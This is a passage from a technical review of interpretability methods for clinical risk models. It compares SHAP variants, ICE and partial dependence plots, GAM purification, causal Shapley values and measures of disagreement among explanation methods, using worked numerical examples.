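Each curve of $g$ shows one predictor's average SHAP value at each value of that predictor. The gap between $f$ and $g$ is the sum of $d$ deviations, one per predictor. Squaring this sum gives $d^2$ products, each at most $\varepsilon$ on average, so the mean squared gap is at most $d^2\varepsilon$.

The prescribing example reaches the bound exactly. Each SHAP value varies by ±0.25 at a fixed value of its predictor, a variance of 0.0625, so the bound is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. The best additive model predicts 0.5 for everyone and is wrong by 0.5 each time, so its squared error is also 0.25. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of predictors grows. With ten predictors and a typical scatter of only 0.05 in each plot, the bound allows a typical error of 0.5, because it covers the case in which all ten deviations have the same sign. Measuring the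 error directly is more useful, and Günther and colleagues suggest doing that to choose the region.

They also prove a rough converse. If a model is everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of an additive one, the average variance of its SHAP values at a fixed predictor value is at most $4\varepsilon^2$. So if a dependence plot has wide scatter, the model is not nearly additive on the scale of the plot.

### What an explanation card contains

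An explanation card is a printed or on-screen summary that adds this kind of check to the SHAP values and states in words what the reader may conclude. The example for doctors begins with the prediction, a score of 0.565, where positive scores mean "sick". It then defines a region from the patient's 50 nearest neighbours. The region covers men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160, cholesterol of 157 to 325 and similar limits on other predictors.

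Each predictor has its own plot below that. A red dot shows the patient, blue dots show the neighbours, and a fitted line shows the average SHAP value. Two dotted lines show how far the prediction could move. To draw them for age, the software takes each patient in the region, varies age across the region's range with everything else fixed, and shifts the resulting curve to pass through that patient's dot. The dotted lines are the highest and lowest of these curves at each age.

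If the dotted lines stay close to the fitted line, the doctor can read the plot roughly as a shape function. They do for the patient with the score of 0.565, but they are so far apart for the patient whose risk falls with age that the plot shows almost nothing about the effect of age. Both predictions come from the same boosted model, so a single check of the whole model would not have replaced the card.

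The card has weaknesses. A region from age 29 to 62 is not very local, and one plot per predictor is a lot to read at the bedside. Günther and colleagues did not test the cards on doctors, and they acknowledge that the SHAP version is technical. A more awkward problem for SHAP is that the lines that answer the doctor's question about age come from rerunning the model, and a plot of the patient's own curve would answer it without SHAP values.

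### When an attribution rules nothing out

The cards grew out of a more general result by much of the same group. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a person can deduce with certainty from an explanation. Suppose a doctor knows that a model is a decision tree and knows its prediction for one patient. Many trees would give that prediction, but fewer would also give the patient's SHAP values. The explanation is informative if ruling out the other trees also rules out at least one pattern of predictions on some random sample of other patients.

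SHAP values are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because a patient's SHAP values depend only on the average prediction and on the model's output at points that share at least one exact value with the patient. A deep tree can put every other patient in the sample in a separate tiny box and give each box any prediction without changing the SHAP values. A fixed depth limit caps the number of boxes, so a tree cannot do this for a large enough sample, and SHAP values become informative.

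The result also covers GAMs whose curves come from trees of unlimited depth, even though SHAP is exact for these models. One SHAP value gives only one point on the age curve, and if the curve may jump anywhere, that point does not constrain the curve at the next age. Adding more patients does not help in principle, because the theorem extends to any finite number of explanations.

How much this matters for a hospital depends on the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires predictors with a continuous distribution, so that two patients almost never share an exact value, which rules out sex and diagnosis codes. It also covers only what can be concluded with certainty. A doctor who thinks risk is unlikely to jump sharply between two neighbouring dots can still learn from a dependence plot, and Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work.

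The reassuring part of the theorem is also weaker than it sounds. A developer could rewrite the twenty-year mortality model described earlier as one tree of limited depth, but the limit could be about 27,000 questions. With that limit, the proof rules out patterns only in samples of more than $2^{27,000}$ patients.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, reach a similar conclusion about the more practical questions of whether raising a predictor raises the prediction and whether changing it has any effect. Their proof does not require interactions. Suppose two models depend only on systolic pressure, predict the same risk at 150, and have the same average prediction over the reference patients, but at 150 one curve rises and the other falls. The SHAP value at 150 is the predicted risk there minus the average, so it is the same in both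 models. A doctor therefore cannot tell from the SHAP value whether a lower pressure would reduce the predicted risk of a patient with a pressure of 150.

The theorem assumes that the predictor can vary in an interval around the patient's value and that some reference patients fall outside that interval. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to follow any local pattern and continue in straight pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Under these conditions, no rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee a better combination of sensitivity and specificity than a guess. This applies to every method whose attributions sum to the prediction minus the average and that treats additive models one predictor at a time, as SHAP does. The theorem does not strictly cover XGBoost, because trees produce steps rather than sloping lines, although the 2025 result on trees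 partly covers this case.

A guarantee must hold even for the worst-case model, so SHAP might do better on real models than the theory implies. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small neural networks on each of five public tabular datasets and checked 20 cases per dataset. They moved each predictor by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the prediction changed. SHAP performed close to random guessing on nearly every task, both at finding the direction that raised the prediction and at finding the predictors the prediction was sensitive to. Simpler methods that examine only the area around the case sometimes did much better. None of the datasets was a clinical risk problem and all the models were neural networks, so SHAP may fail to a different degree with boosted trees trained on patient records.

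The mistake that Bilodeau and colleagues describe occurs in medicine. Liu and colleagues, whose study of cancer trials they cite, took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result. A value of zero does not support that conclusion, because interactions can cancel, as in the age example above.

### Plotting the black box directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model repeatedly. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% sensitivity whether a smooth model responds to small changes in any of ten predictors together. For one predictor and one patient, a few dozen runs are enough. The software sets systolic pressure to 100, 105, 110 and so on, keeps the rest of the patient's record fixed, and plots the predictions. *midr* (2025) calls this a ceteris paribus ("other things equal") curve.

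*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which draw such a curve for every patient. The average of the curves is the partial dependence plot described earlier. In the paper's simulation, the outcome rises with a predictor at a slope of 5 in half of the cases and falls at the same rate in the other half, depending on the sign of another predictor. When boosted trees were fitted to 1,000 simulated cases, the partial dependence plot was almost flat, so the predictor appeared not to matter. The individual curves formed two bundles, one rising and one falling.

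For interventional SHAP, the single-predictor term $f_i$ in the formula above is the partial dependence curve, shifted to average zero. A SHAP dependence plot therefore shows this curve plus a share of each interaction involving the predictor.

Individual curves can also be used to test for interactions. If a predictor has none, its curves differ only in height. Goldstein and colleagues make differences in shape easier to see by shifting all the curves to start from the same point. In housing data from Boston, the average curve for the age of homes was largely flat, but the shifted curves spread out by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring them by home size showed that they spread out because predicted prices rose with age in districts with larger homes and fell in districts with smaller ones. As with dependence plots, clinical users should run this test in log-odds.

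These plots give most of the information about a black-box model that shape functions give about a GAM. However, a shape function fully describes a predictor's contribution, whereas a patient's curve holds only while the patient's other predictors stay fixed. Drawing the curves also means running the model on combinations of predictor values that may not occur in any patient, which is a problem when predictors are correlated.

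In *Towards interpretable machine learning for clinical decision support*, Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues turn the plots into a model. Using data from 7,532 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III, they trained several black boxes to predict death in hospital. They then extracted functions of one and two predictors by holding all the others at their medians, and kept only the useful ones with a selection method. Their neural network had an AUROC of 0.815 on test patients, and the model built from 12 extracted functions had 0.812. Replacing a random forest in the same way lowered the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.770. An EBM reached 0.793 and plain logistic regression 0.797. With 1,507 test patients, each figure is uncertain by almost 0.04 either way, so the differences could be due to chance. On these data, replacing the neural network with readable functions barely lowered the AUROC, but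 the data contained little that a complex model could find and logistic regression could not.

### Pair terms in a glass-box model

A glass-box model with pair terms seems to escape these problems, because anyone can see its curves and heat maps. But a model's predictions do not determine those plots. The prescribing score can be written in either of these ways:

| Version | Intercept | Infection curve | Antibiotic curve | Pair heat map |
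|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured from a patient with neither | 1 | −1 if present | −1 if given | +2 if both, otherwise 0 |
| Measured from the average | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 if they match, −0.5 if not |

The two rows give identical predictions for every patient. A reader would conclude from the top row that antibiotics lower the score by 1 unless the patient is infected, and from the bottom row that antibiotics have no effect of their own. Starting from a median patient, as Walters and colleagues do, gives plots like the top row.

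*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that this freedom allows contradictory readings of a single model. Two clinical rules, "risk if both signs are present" and "risk if either sign is present", look like different interactions. After each sign's average effect is separated out, both rules contain the matching pattern of the prescribing score at half the size, positive for one rule and negative for the other.

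Purification restricts a pair term to what the single-predictor curves cannot express. The algorithm averages each row of the pair's heat map, weighting each cell by its number of patients. It subtracts that average from the row and adds it to the matching point on the single-predictor curve. It does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero. It also moves any average left in a curve to the intercept.

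In the top row of the table, the heat map averages 0 for uninfected patients and 1 for infected ones. Moving the 1 to the infection curve cancels the curve's −1. The heat map's columns now average −0.5 without the drug and +0.5 with it. Moving these averages to the antibiotic curve makes that curve −0.5 throughout, and this constant goes into the intercept. These steps produce the bottom row without changing any prediction. One pass is enough if every cell has the same number of patients. Otherwise, the amount still to be moved at least halves with each pass.

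Even after purification makes the plots unique, a reader needs both the curves and the heat maps. In the purified version, both curves are flat, so a reader who skips the heat map will conclude that the antibiotic is irrelevant. To find out how the model's prediction for one patient would change if a value changed, the reader has to add the change on the predictor's curve to the change on every heat map that includes it. The plots contain all the information needed for this calculation, unlike a SHAP value.

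Lengerich and colleagues measured how much purification matters in practice. On California house prices, the raw heat map of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed the error. In an EBM predicting death in intensive care from MIMIC-III data, purification barely changed the age curve, because EBMs fit single-feature curves before pairs. It substantially changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney marker involved in many interactions. It also visibly changed the age curve in boosted trees with two questions each, which don't fit single-feature curves first.

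The purified plots also depend on which patients supply the weights. Suppose that only 10% of patients in the prescribing example have an infection, while half still get the antibiotic. Under the same scoring rule, the average score is now 0.9 without the antibiotic and 0.1 with it, so the antibiotic curve, which was flat, drops by 0.8. In the intensive-care data, the blood urea nitrogen curve led to different readings near a value of 50 depending on whether the weights came from the actual patients or were equal for all cells. Two hospitals with the same EBM but different patients could correctly publish different curves for it.

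Purified curves are often rougher than the originals. Purification does not change the model, so the roughness must have been hidden in the heat maps. Lengerich and colleagues take it as a sign that tree-based models overfit their pair terms. In preliminary tests, they could often simplify the purified curves, which sometimes made the model slightly more accurate on new data.

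## Mathematical results for correlated predictors

Clinical measurements are often correlated. For example, failing kidneys raise both creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, and people with a high body mass index (BMI) usually have a wide waist. SHAP software has to fill in values for the predictors it treats as unknown. The common rules for doing so agree when predictors are independent, but can give different SHAP values for the same patient and model when predictors are correlated.

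### Three rules for hidden predictors

Interventional SHAP, as described earlier, borrows the hidden values from reference patients, whether or not they resemble this one:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Observational SHAP averages the model's predictions only over patients who share the known values:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ holds the patient's known values, $X$ is a randomly chosen patient and $\bar S$ is the set of hidden predictors. If a patient's creatinine is known to be high, the interventional rule fills in blood urea nitrogen with values from everyone, and the observational rule uses values from people with equally high creatinine. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* that many papers call the interventional version "marginal" and the observational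 version "conditional".

Tree-path-dependent SHAP works only for tree models. In each tree, it follows the patient's branch at splits on known predictors. At splits on hidden predictors, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training patients who took each one.

The three rules can give different results even for a single small tree. Suppose a tree trained on 1,000 patients first splits them by whether they are over 65. It predicts a 5% risk for the 600 younger patients. It then splits the 400 older patients by creatinine, predicting 10% for the 200 with normal creatinine and 30% for the 200 with raised creatinine. Twenty of the younger patients also have raised creatinine, but the tree doesn't use creatinine in that group. The average prediction is 11%. For an older patient with raised creatinine, the rules give the following results.

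| | Interventional | Observational | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk if only age is known | 14.4% | 20% | 20% |
| Average risk if only creatinine is known | 15% | 27.7% | 15% |
| SHAP value of age (points) | 9.2 | 5.6 | 12 |
| SHAP value of creatinine (points) | 9.8 | 13.4 | 7 |

Each of the three pairs of SHAP values adds up to 19 points, but age ranks first under one rule, creatinine under another, and the two nearly tie under the third. The path-dependent rule matches the observational one when age is known, because the counts below the age split include only older patients. It matches the interventional one when creatinine is known, because the age split uses counts from all patients. The path-dependent SHAP values therefore depend on the order of the tree's splits.

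For tree models, the SHAP package uses the interventional rule if the developer supplies a reference dataset and the path-dependent rule if not. Kernel SHAP is interventional. The shapiq package uses the path-dependent rule for trees by default. Observational values usually require separate software, such as the R package shapr. A clinical paper that reports only "SHAP values for XGBoost" could have used either the interventional or the path-dependent rule.

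### Credit for a predictor the model never uses

The interventional and observational rules differ most clearly when the model ignores one of the predictors. Suppose two predictors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are standardised to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. The model's score is $x_1$, so the average score is 0, and a patient with a value of 2 on both predictors has a score of 2.

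*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for the observational averages when predictors follow a joint normal distribution. In this case, a patient with $x_2 = 2$ has an expected $x_1$ of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

| Known about the patient | Interventional average | Observational average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1.8 |
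| Both | 2 | 2 |

Under the interventional rule, revealing $x_2$ never changes the average prediction, so $x_1$ gets 2 and $x_2$ gets 0. Under the observational rule, revealing $x_1$ adds 2 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so it gets 1.1. Revealing $x_2$ adds 1.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets 0.9, which is nearly half of the credit even though the model never uses $x_2$.

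For any patient, the same calculation gives $x_2$ an attribution of $0.45x_2$ and $x_1$ an attribution of $x_1 - 0.45x_2$. An observational dependence plot for $x_2$ would therefore rise, although the model's shape function for $x_2$ is flat. The plot for $x_1$ would show vertical scatter even though the model has no interactions, so readers can take scatter as a sign of interaction only if the SHAP values are interventional. The path-dependent rule gives $x_2$ an attribution of zero because no tree splits on it.

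This does not contradict Shapley's condition that a player who never adds anything gets nothing. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the condition applies to the game, which is the table of averages above, and not to the model itself. In the observational game, $x_2$ does add something.

### True to the model or true to the data

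Janzing and colleagues think that crediting $x_2$ is a mistake, because a program's inputs cause its output and changing the value entered for $x_2$ never changes this model's score. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the observational formula and used the interventional one as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional formula is the correct one, and that researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating the observational averages more accurately are making it worse.

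Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, formalize the idea as a requirement called Dummy, under which a predictor that the model does not use must get an attribution of zero. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 people with diabetes, using a method that kept only three of the ten predictors. Observational SHAP still gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. They also show that a predictor's attribution can fall when raising that predictor raises the score. Suppose the score is $100x + y$ and there are three equally common kinds of patient, with $(x, y)$ equal to (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 in a patient with $x = 1$ raises the score by 1, but the SHAP value of $y$ falls from about +16 to about −8. This happens because $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$ in these data, so observational SHAP attributes part of the effect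 of $x = 1$ to $y = 0$.

The case for the observational rule is that interventional attributions can depend on which of several similar models training happens to produce. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, a model could use $x_1$, $x_2$ or their average and make similar predictions for most patients. For the patient with a value of 2 on both, all three models predict 2.

| Model's score | Interventional SHAP ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Observational SHAP ($x_1$, $x_2$) |
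|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2, 0 | 1.1, 0.9 |
| Average of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 2 | 0.9, 1.1 |

Interventional SHAP values depend on which of the three models the developer happened to get, while observational SHAP values mostly reflect what the models have in common, which is a fact about the patients.

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither interventional nor observational SHAP is right in general. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey, using age, income, systolic pressure and waist circumference. BMI was not in the model, so interventional SHAP gave it no credit, but observational SHAP gave it some because BMI is correlated with the model's predictors. If a developer deliberately leaves out a sensitive characteristic, such as ethnicity, observational SHAP can similarly reveal that the model has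 picked it up through other predictors.

They support each rule with one experiment. In a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional SHAP value is exactly the change in score from resetting that feature. The numerical tests by Janzing and colleagues have the same weakness, since they define the correct attribution with the interventional formula.

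Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Observational SHAP ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than interventional SHAP did. But interventional SHAP gave similar results after they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated predictors. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas estimating the observational values took six hours.

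Users of a deployed risk model usually want to know which inputs produced a score, and the interventional rule identifies them. A researcher looking for new disease markers has more reason to spread credit among correlated predictors, and the leukaemia result suggests doing this in the model itself if possible.

### Impossible patients and redundant predictors

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two rules a catch-22 because each has its own problem.

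The interventional rule evaluates the model on patients who cannot exist. If a model uses height, weight and BMI, the software will combine a patient's own height and weight with someone else's BMI. The training data contained no such combinations, so the model's output for them is arbitrary, but it still goes into the average. Slack and co-workers, whom Kumar and colleagues cite, exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, so the resulting explanations looked fair. Impossible patients do no harm in a GAM without interactions, because each curve is read only at values that real patients have, but boosted trees with interactions lack this protection.

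The observational rule avoids creating impossible patients, but it requires the distribution of the hidden predictors for every possible group of known ones. Exact matches in the data quickly become too few to estimate these distributions. If none of a patient's values occurs in anyone else, the first value revealed narrows the comparison group to that patient alone, so every predictor gets the same SHAP value. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this in the diabetes data after adding a tiny amount of noise. Accepting near matches helps, but the SHAP values then depend on how "near" is defined. Olsen and colleagues compared many estimation methods and found that those assuming a particular distribution were the most accurate when the assumption was nearly right. For unknown distributions, which are the norm in medicine, they recommend either a generative model of the predictors or a regression of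 the same form as the model being explained. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses pretrained models for the same task.

Observational values also depend on which predictors the developer includes. In the fever-and-cough model described earlier, a patient with both symptoms gets 30 points for each. Suppose the record stores cough twice, once from the nurse and once from the doctor, and the entries always match. Under the formula in Kumar and colleagues, fever now gets 33.3 points and each cough entry gets 13.3. The predictions are unchanged, but fever looks much more important than either cough entry, and the two cough entries total less than 30.

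Frye and co-workers propose averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a copy of another predictor gets no attribution if it comes later. Kumar and colleagues reply that the attributions then depend heavily on how much causal knowledge the developer has.

Chen and colleagues, writing partly in response to this critique, deny that having two versions of SHAP is a critical flaw, since each is meaningful in its proper setting. This fairly answers the complaint that SHAP is ambiguous, but it doesn't help a developer who has picked a version and now has to deal with impossible patients or duplicated predictors. Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the two versions agree, but leave this to future work.

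### Relevant predictors with a SHAP value of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva object to SHAP using a logical argument that does not depend on correlation between predictors. They began the argument in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). For a yes-or-no classifier, some groups of a patient's values guarantee the result whatever the other values are. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a predictor relevant if it belongs to at least one such group in which every value is needed for the guarantee, and irrelevant otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that irrelevant predictors can have non-zero SHAP values, that relevant ones can have a value of zero, and that an irrelevant predictor can outrank a relevant one.

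Two small alarms show how this happens. In both, all findings are independent and present in half of patients.

The first alarm sounds if lactate (a blood marker of poor oxygen supply) is raised or blood pressure is low. For a patient with raised lactate and normal blood pressure, the alarm would sound whatever the pressure. But it sounds for 75% of all patients and only 50% of those with normal pressure, so normal pressure gets a SHAP value of −0.125 and raised lactate gets +0.375.

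The second alarm uses test A for patients with diabetes and test B for everyone else. For a patient who has diabetes and is positive on both tests, diabetes is relevant because diabetes and a positive test A together guarantee the alarm and neither does so alone. Yet the SHAP value of diabetes is exactly 0, because knowing about it raises the chance of an alarm in some cases and lowers it in others, and these effects cancel. Test A gets 0.375. Test B gets 0.125, although the alarm does not use it for this patient.

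*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed". *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows failures in other kinds of model and proves that an irrelevant predictor can have the largest SHAP value. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that such examples are artificial with initial experiments that found the same problem in publicly available classifiers.

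Later papers in the series attribute the problem to the averages $v(S)$ and keep Shapley's rule. One replacement in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) sets $v(S)$ to 1 if the known values guarantee the classification and to 0 otherwise. With this change, lactate gets 1 and pressure gets 0 in the first alarm. In the second, test A gets two thirds, and test B and diabetes get one sixth each. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires a predictor's score to be zero exactly when the predictor is irrelevant. These scores are at least as hard to compute as the exact SHAP values in earlier work.

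A defender of SHAP can answer that relevance is a different question. A clinician could say that the first alarm sounded because of the lactate and despite the normal pressure, which matches the SHAP values of +0.375 and −0.125. Janzing and colleagues make a similar point about SHAP values of zero, since a patient's value that is exactly average contributes nothing to the gap between this prediction and the average one. The logical criterion is also of little use for a continuous risk score, because changing almost any predictor changes the score, which makes almost every predictor in the model relevant. The objection is strongest when software turns the score into a yes-or-no alert and staff want to know what triggered it.

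### Equally accurate GAMs with different curves

Shape functions need no rule for hidden predictors because plotting them hides none, but correlation has already caused the same ambiguity during training. Suppose the true log-odds of an outcome are $x_1$, and a GAM learns the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$ instead. With a correlation of 0.9, its log-odds are typically off by about 0.22, or two percentage points for a patient at 10% risk. However, the curve for $x_2$ now slopes clearly upward when it should be flat. The interventional column in the table of three models also lists the heights of each GAM's curves.

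Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared methods of fitting GAMs on ten datasets, six of them medical. They used EBMs, XGBoost limited to one split per tree, smooth splines, and FLAM, which favours flat curves with few jumps. The average AUROC of these four methods ranged only from 0.864 to 0.866, but their curves often disagreed. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, a spline GAM showed a strong effect of race (AUROC 0.743), while a variant of the EBM showed none (0.745).

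An ordinary explainable boosting machine (EBM) trains on the predictors in turn, so correlated predictors share the credit, much as in an elastic net. In a variant that always picks the predictor that reduces the error most, strong predictors absorb the signal of weaker ones correlated with them. Comparing these two models isolates the role of correlation best, because both use the same kind of trees. The variant's curves for race and sex were flat or nearly flat. Removing race from the ordinary EBM raised its overall prediction error by only 0.1%, so overall accuracy was little help in deciding whether race belonged in the model.

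A flat curve for a sensitive predictor is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair, because the bias may have moved to another curve. Chang and colleagues also found that the variant did worse on some small groups. On census data, its error was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall and 19% higher for the 271 people recorded as "other" race, though the estimate for so small a group is rough.

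Some of the disagreement between GAMs comes from the shapes each algorithm tends to fit, not from correlation. To measure this, Chang and colleagues kept the predictors from real datasets but generated new outcomes from GAMs with known curves. Each algorithm tended to recover the true curves best when the same algorithm had generated them. The tree-based GAMs showed a sudden jump at a systolic pressure of 225 even when the true curve was smooth, while splines smoothed over real jumps.

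They scored how well each method recovered the true curves in its worst case, from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best. FLAM averaged 54, XGBoost 52, the EBM 38 and splines 35, so the EBM ranked in the middle on the criterion that matters most to someone reading a curve. They still recommend the tree-based GAMs, because EBMs and XGBoost ranked highest across six criteria that included accuracy and anomaly detection. Caruana, a co-author, helped to develop EBMs.

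The error bars that InterpretML draws around EBM curves do not show how much the curves depend on the way the algorithm divides credit among correlated predictors, because it uses the same approach on every subsample. Developers can learn more by fitting two or three kinds of GAM and comparing the curves before showing any to clinicians.

### Why neither display shows cause

Even if every algorithm produced the same curve, it would describe only an association. In the five-year mortality model of Chen and colleagues, higher systolic pressure and a wider waist both lowered the predicted risk of death. Interventional SHAP and the model's coefficients correctly show this pattern, but it is not a reason to raise a patient's blood pressure. One plausible explanation is that serious illness lowers both weight and blood pressure before death. Treatment can also distort a curve, for example when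 patients with an alarming result get better care.

The name "interventional" can be misleading, because the intervention only changes a number in the computer. Janzing and colleagues state that they mean only the causal link from a program's inputs to its output, and that in the real world the predicted condition may cause the predictor. For example, a tumour raises the level of a blood marker, but lowering the marker would not shrink the tumour. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn in the SHAP documentation, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, against assuming that SHAP identifies what decision makers should change to get a different outcome.

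Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, analysed networks of variables with known dependencies and found that removing a predictor with a high SHAP value does not necessarily make predictions worse. In the earlier example, $x_1$ gets all the interventional credit, but a model retrained on $x_2$ alone would lose only part of its accuracy.

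*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that uses causal knowledge. It calculates $v(S)$ from how the hidden predictors would change if someone set the known ones to the patient's values. In the example where the score is $x_1$, the result depends on why the two predictors are correlated. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, as salt intake raises blood pressure, setting $x_2$ to 2 raises the expected $x_1$ to 1.8, and the SHAP values are 1.1 and 0.9. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or a third factor causes both, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and the values are 2 and 0. A correlation of 0.9 fits all of these explanations, so the developer has to supply the causal diagram from medical knowledge.

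If the causal diagram is correct, causal Shapley values show how a change in the patient would affect the model's prediction. They do not show whether the change would improve the patient's health, because the patterns the model learned may result from patients' illness or treatment. Finding that out requires a trial or a study designed to estimate the effect of treatment.

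## Computational tests of whether explanation methods agree

SHAP is one of several methods that assign a number to each predictor in a trained model. Two of these methods often give different results for the same prediction. Some of the difference is error, such as sampling noise. The rest arises because the methods measure different quantities, in which case both results can be correct.

### LIME, gradients and permutation importance

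LIME explains one prediction by fitting a linear model around it. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the patient's record, runs the black-box model on each, and fits the linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the patient. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Unlike SHAP values, they do not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out, a reader cannot easily check that the explanation is complete.

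Gradient methods use the model's slope, the rate at which its output changes as one predictor rises. The plain gradient is the slope at the patient's values. Gradient × input multiplies that slope by the patient's value for the predictor. SmoothGrad averages the slope over points near the patient. Integrated Gradients averages it along a straight path from a chosen baseline to the patient, then multiplies by the difference between the patient's value and the baseline value. These methods suit logistic regression and neural networks but not trees, because a tree's output is a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere.

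Permutation importance is the drop in a model's AUROC, or another measure of accuracy, when one predictor's values are shuffled among the patients. Calculating it requires the true outcomes, and it describes the whole model rather than individual patients. If a model has picked up a chance pattern in patients' room numbers, the room number will have non-zero SHAP values, but shuffling it will not worsen predictions for new patients.

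A linear model shows how far methods that explain predictions for single patients can diverge without any error. Suppose the log-odds of a stroke rise by 0.02 for each mm Hg of systolic pressure and by 0.03 for each year of age. Patients average 130 mm Hg and 65 years, with standard deviations of 20 and 15. One patient has a pressure of 160 mm Hg and is 70 years old.

| Method | Quantity | Pressure | Age |
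|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope per unit | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| LIME, without binning | Slope per standard deviation | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Gradient × input | Slope times the patient's value | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| SHAP | Slope times the distance from the average | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Age ranks first under the gradient and LIME, while pressure ranks first under the other two methods. A doctor who wants to know why this patient's risk is above average needs the SHAP row. The LIME row shows which predictor would change the score more if it moved by a typical amount.

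### Six measures of agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement, they meant differences in the top predictors, their order, or their signs. All but one thought that the sizes of the attributions could not be compared between methods.

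Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. To see how they work, take two explanations of one patient's risk.

| Predictor | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Age | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Creatinine | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Heart rate | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Sodium | +0.1 | +0.2 |

Four of the measures use only the top few predictors, ranked by size regardless of sign. Here they use the top three, which are lactate, age and creatinine in both explanations. The other two measures use any set of predictors the user chooses, here all five.

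| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three that appear in both lists | 3/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same rank | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and the same sign | 0/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.8 |
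| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of predictors in the same order | 8/10 |

The same two explanations agree perfectly on one measure and not at all on another. Their rank correlation is 0.8, even though they differ on the main reason for the patient's risk and give creatinine opposite signs. Kendall's rank correlation, another common measure, is the share of feature pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

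### How often the methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and the four gradient methods on four non-clinical datasets: COMPAS (4,937 criminal defendants, seven predictors), German loan applicants (1,000 people, 20 predictors), news articles, and photographs. On the two tabular datasets, they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees. The seven COMPAS predictors form only 128 groups, so Kernel SHAP could use all of them and its values contained no error from sampling groups.

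The methods still disagreed. For the neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, so predictors that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was stronger on the loan data, and it was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression. On the news articles, where every word is a predictor, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

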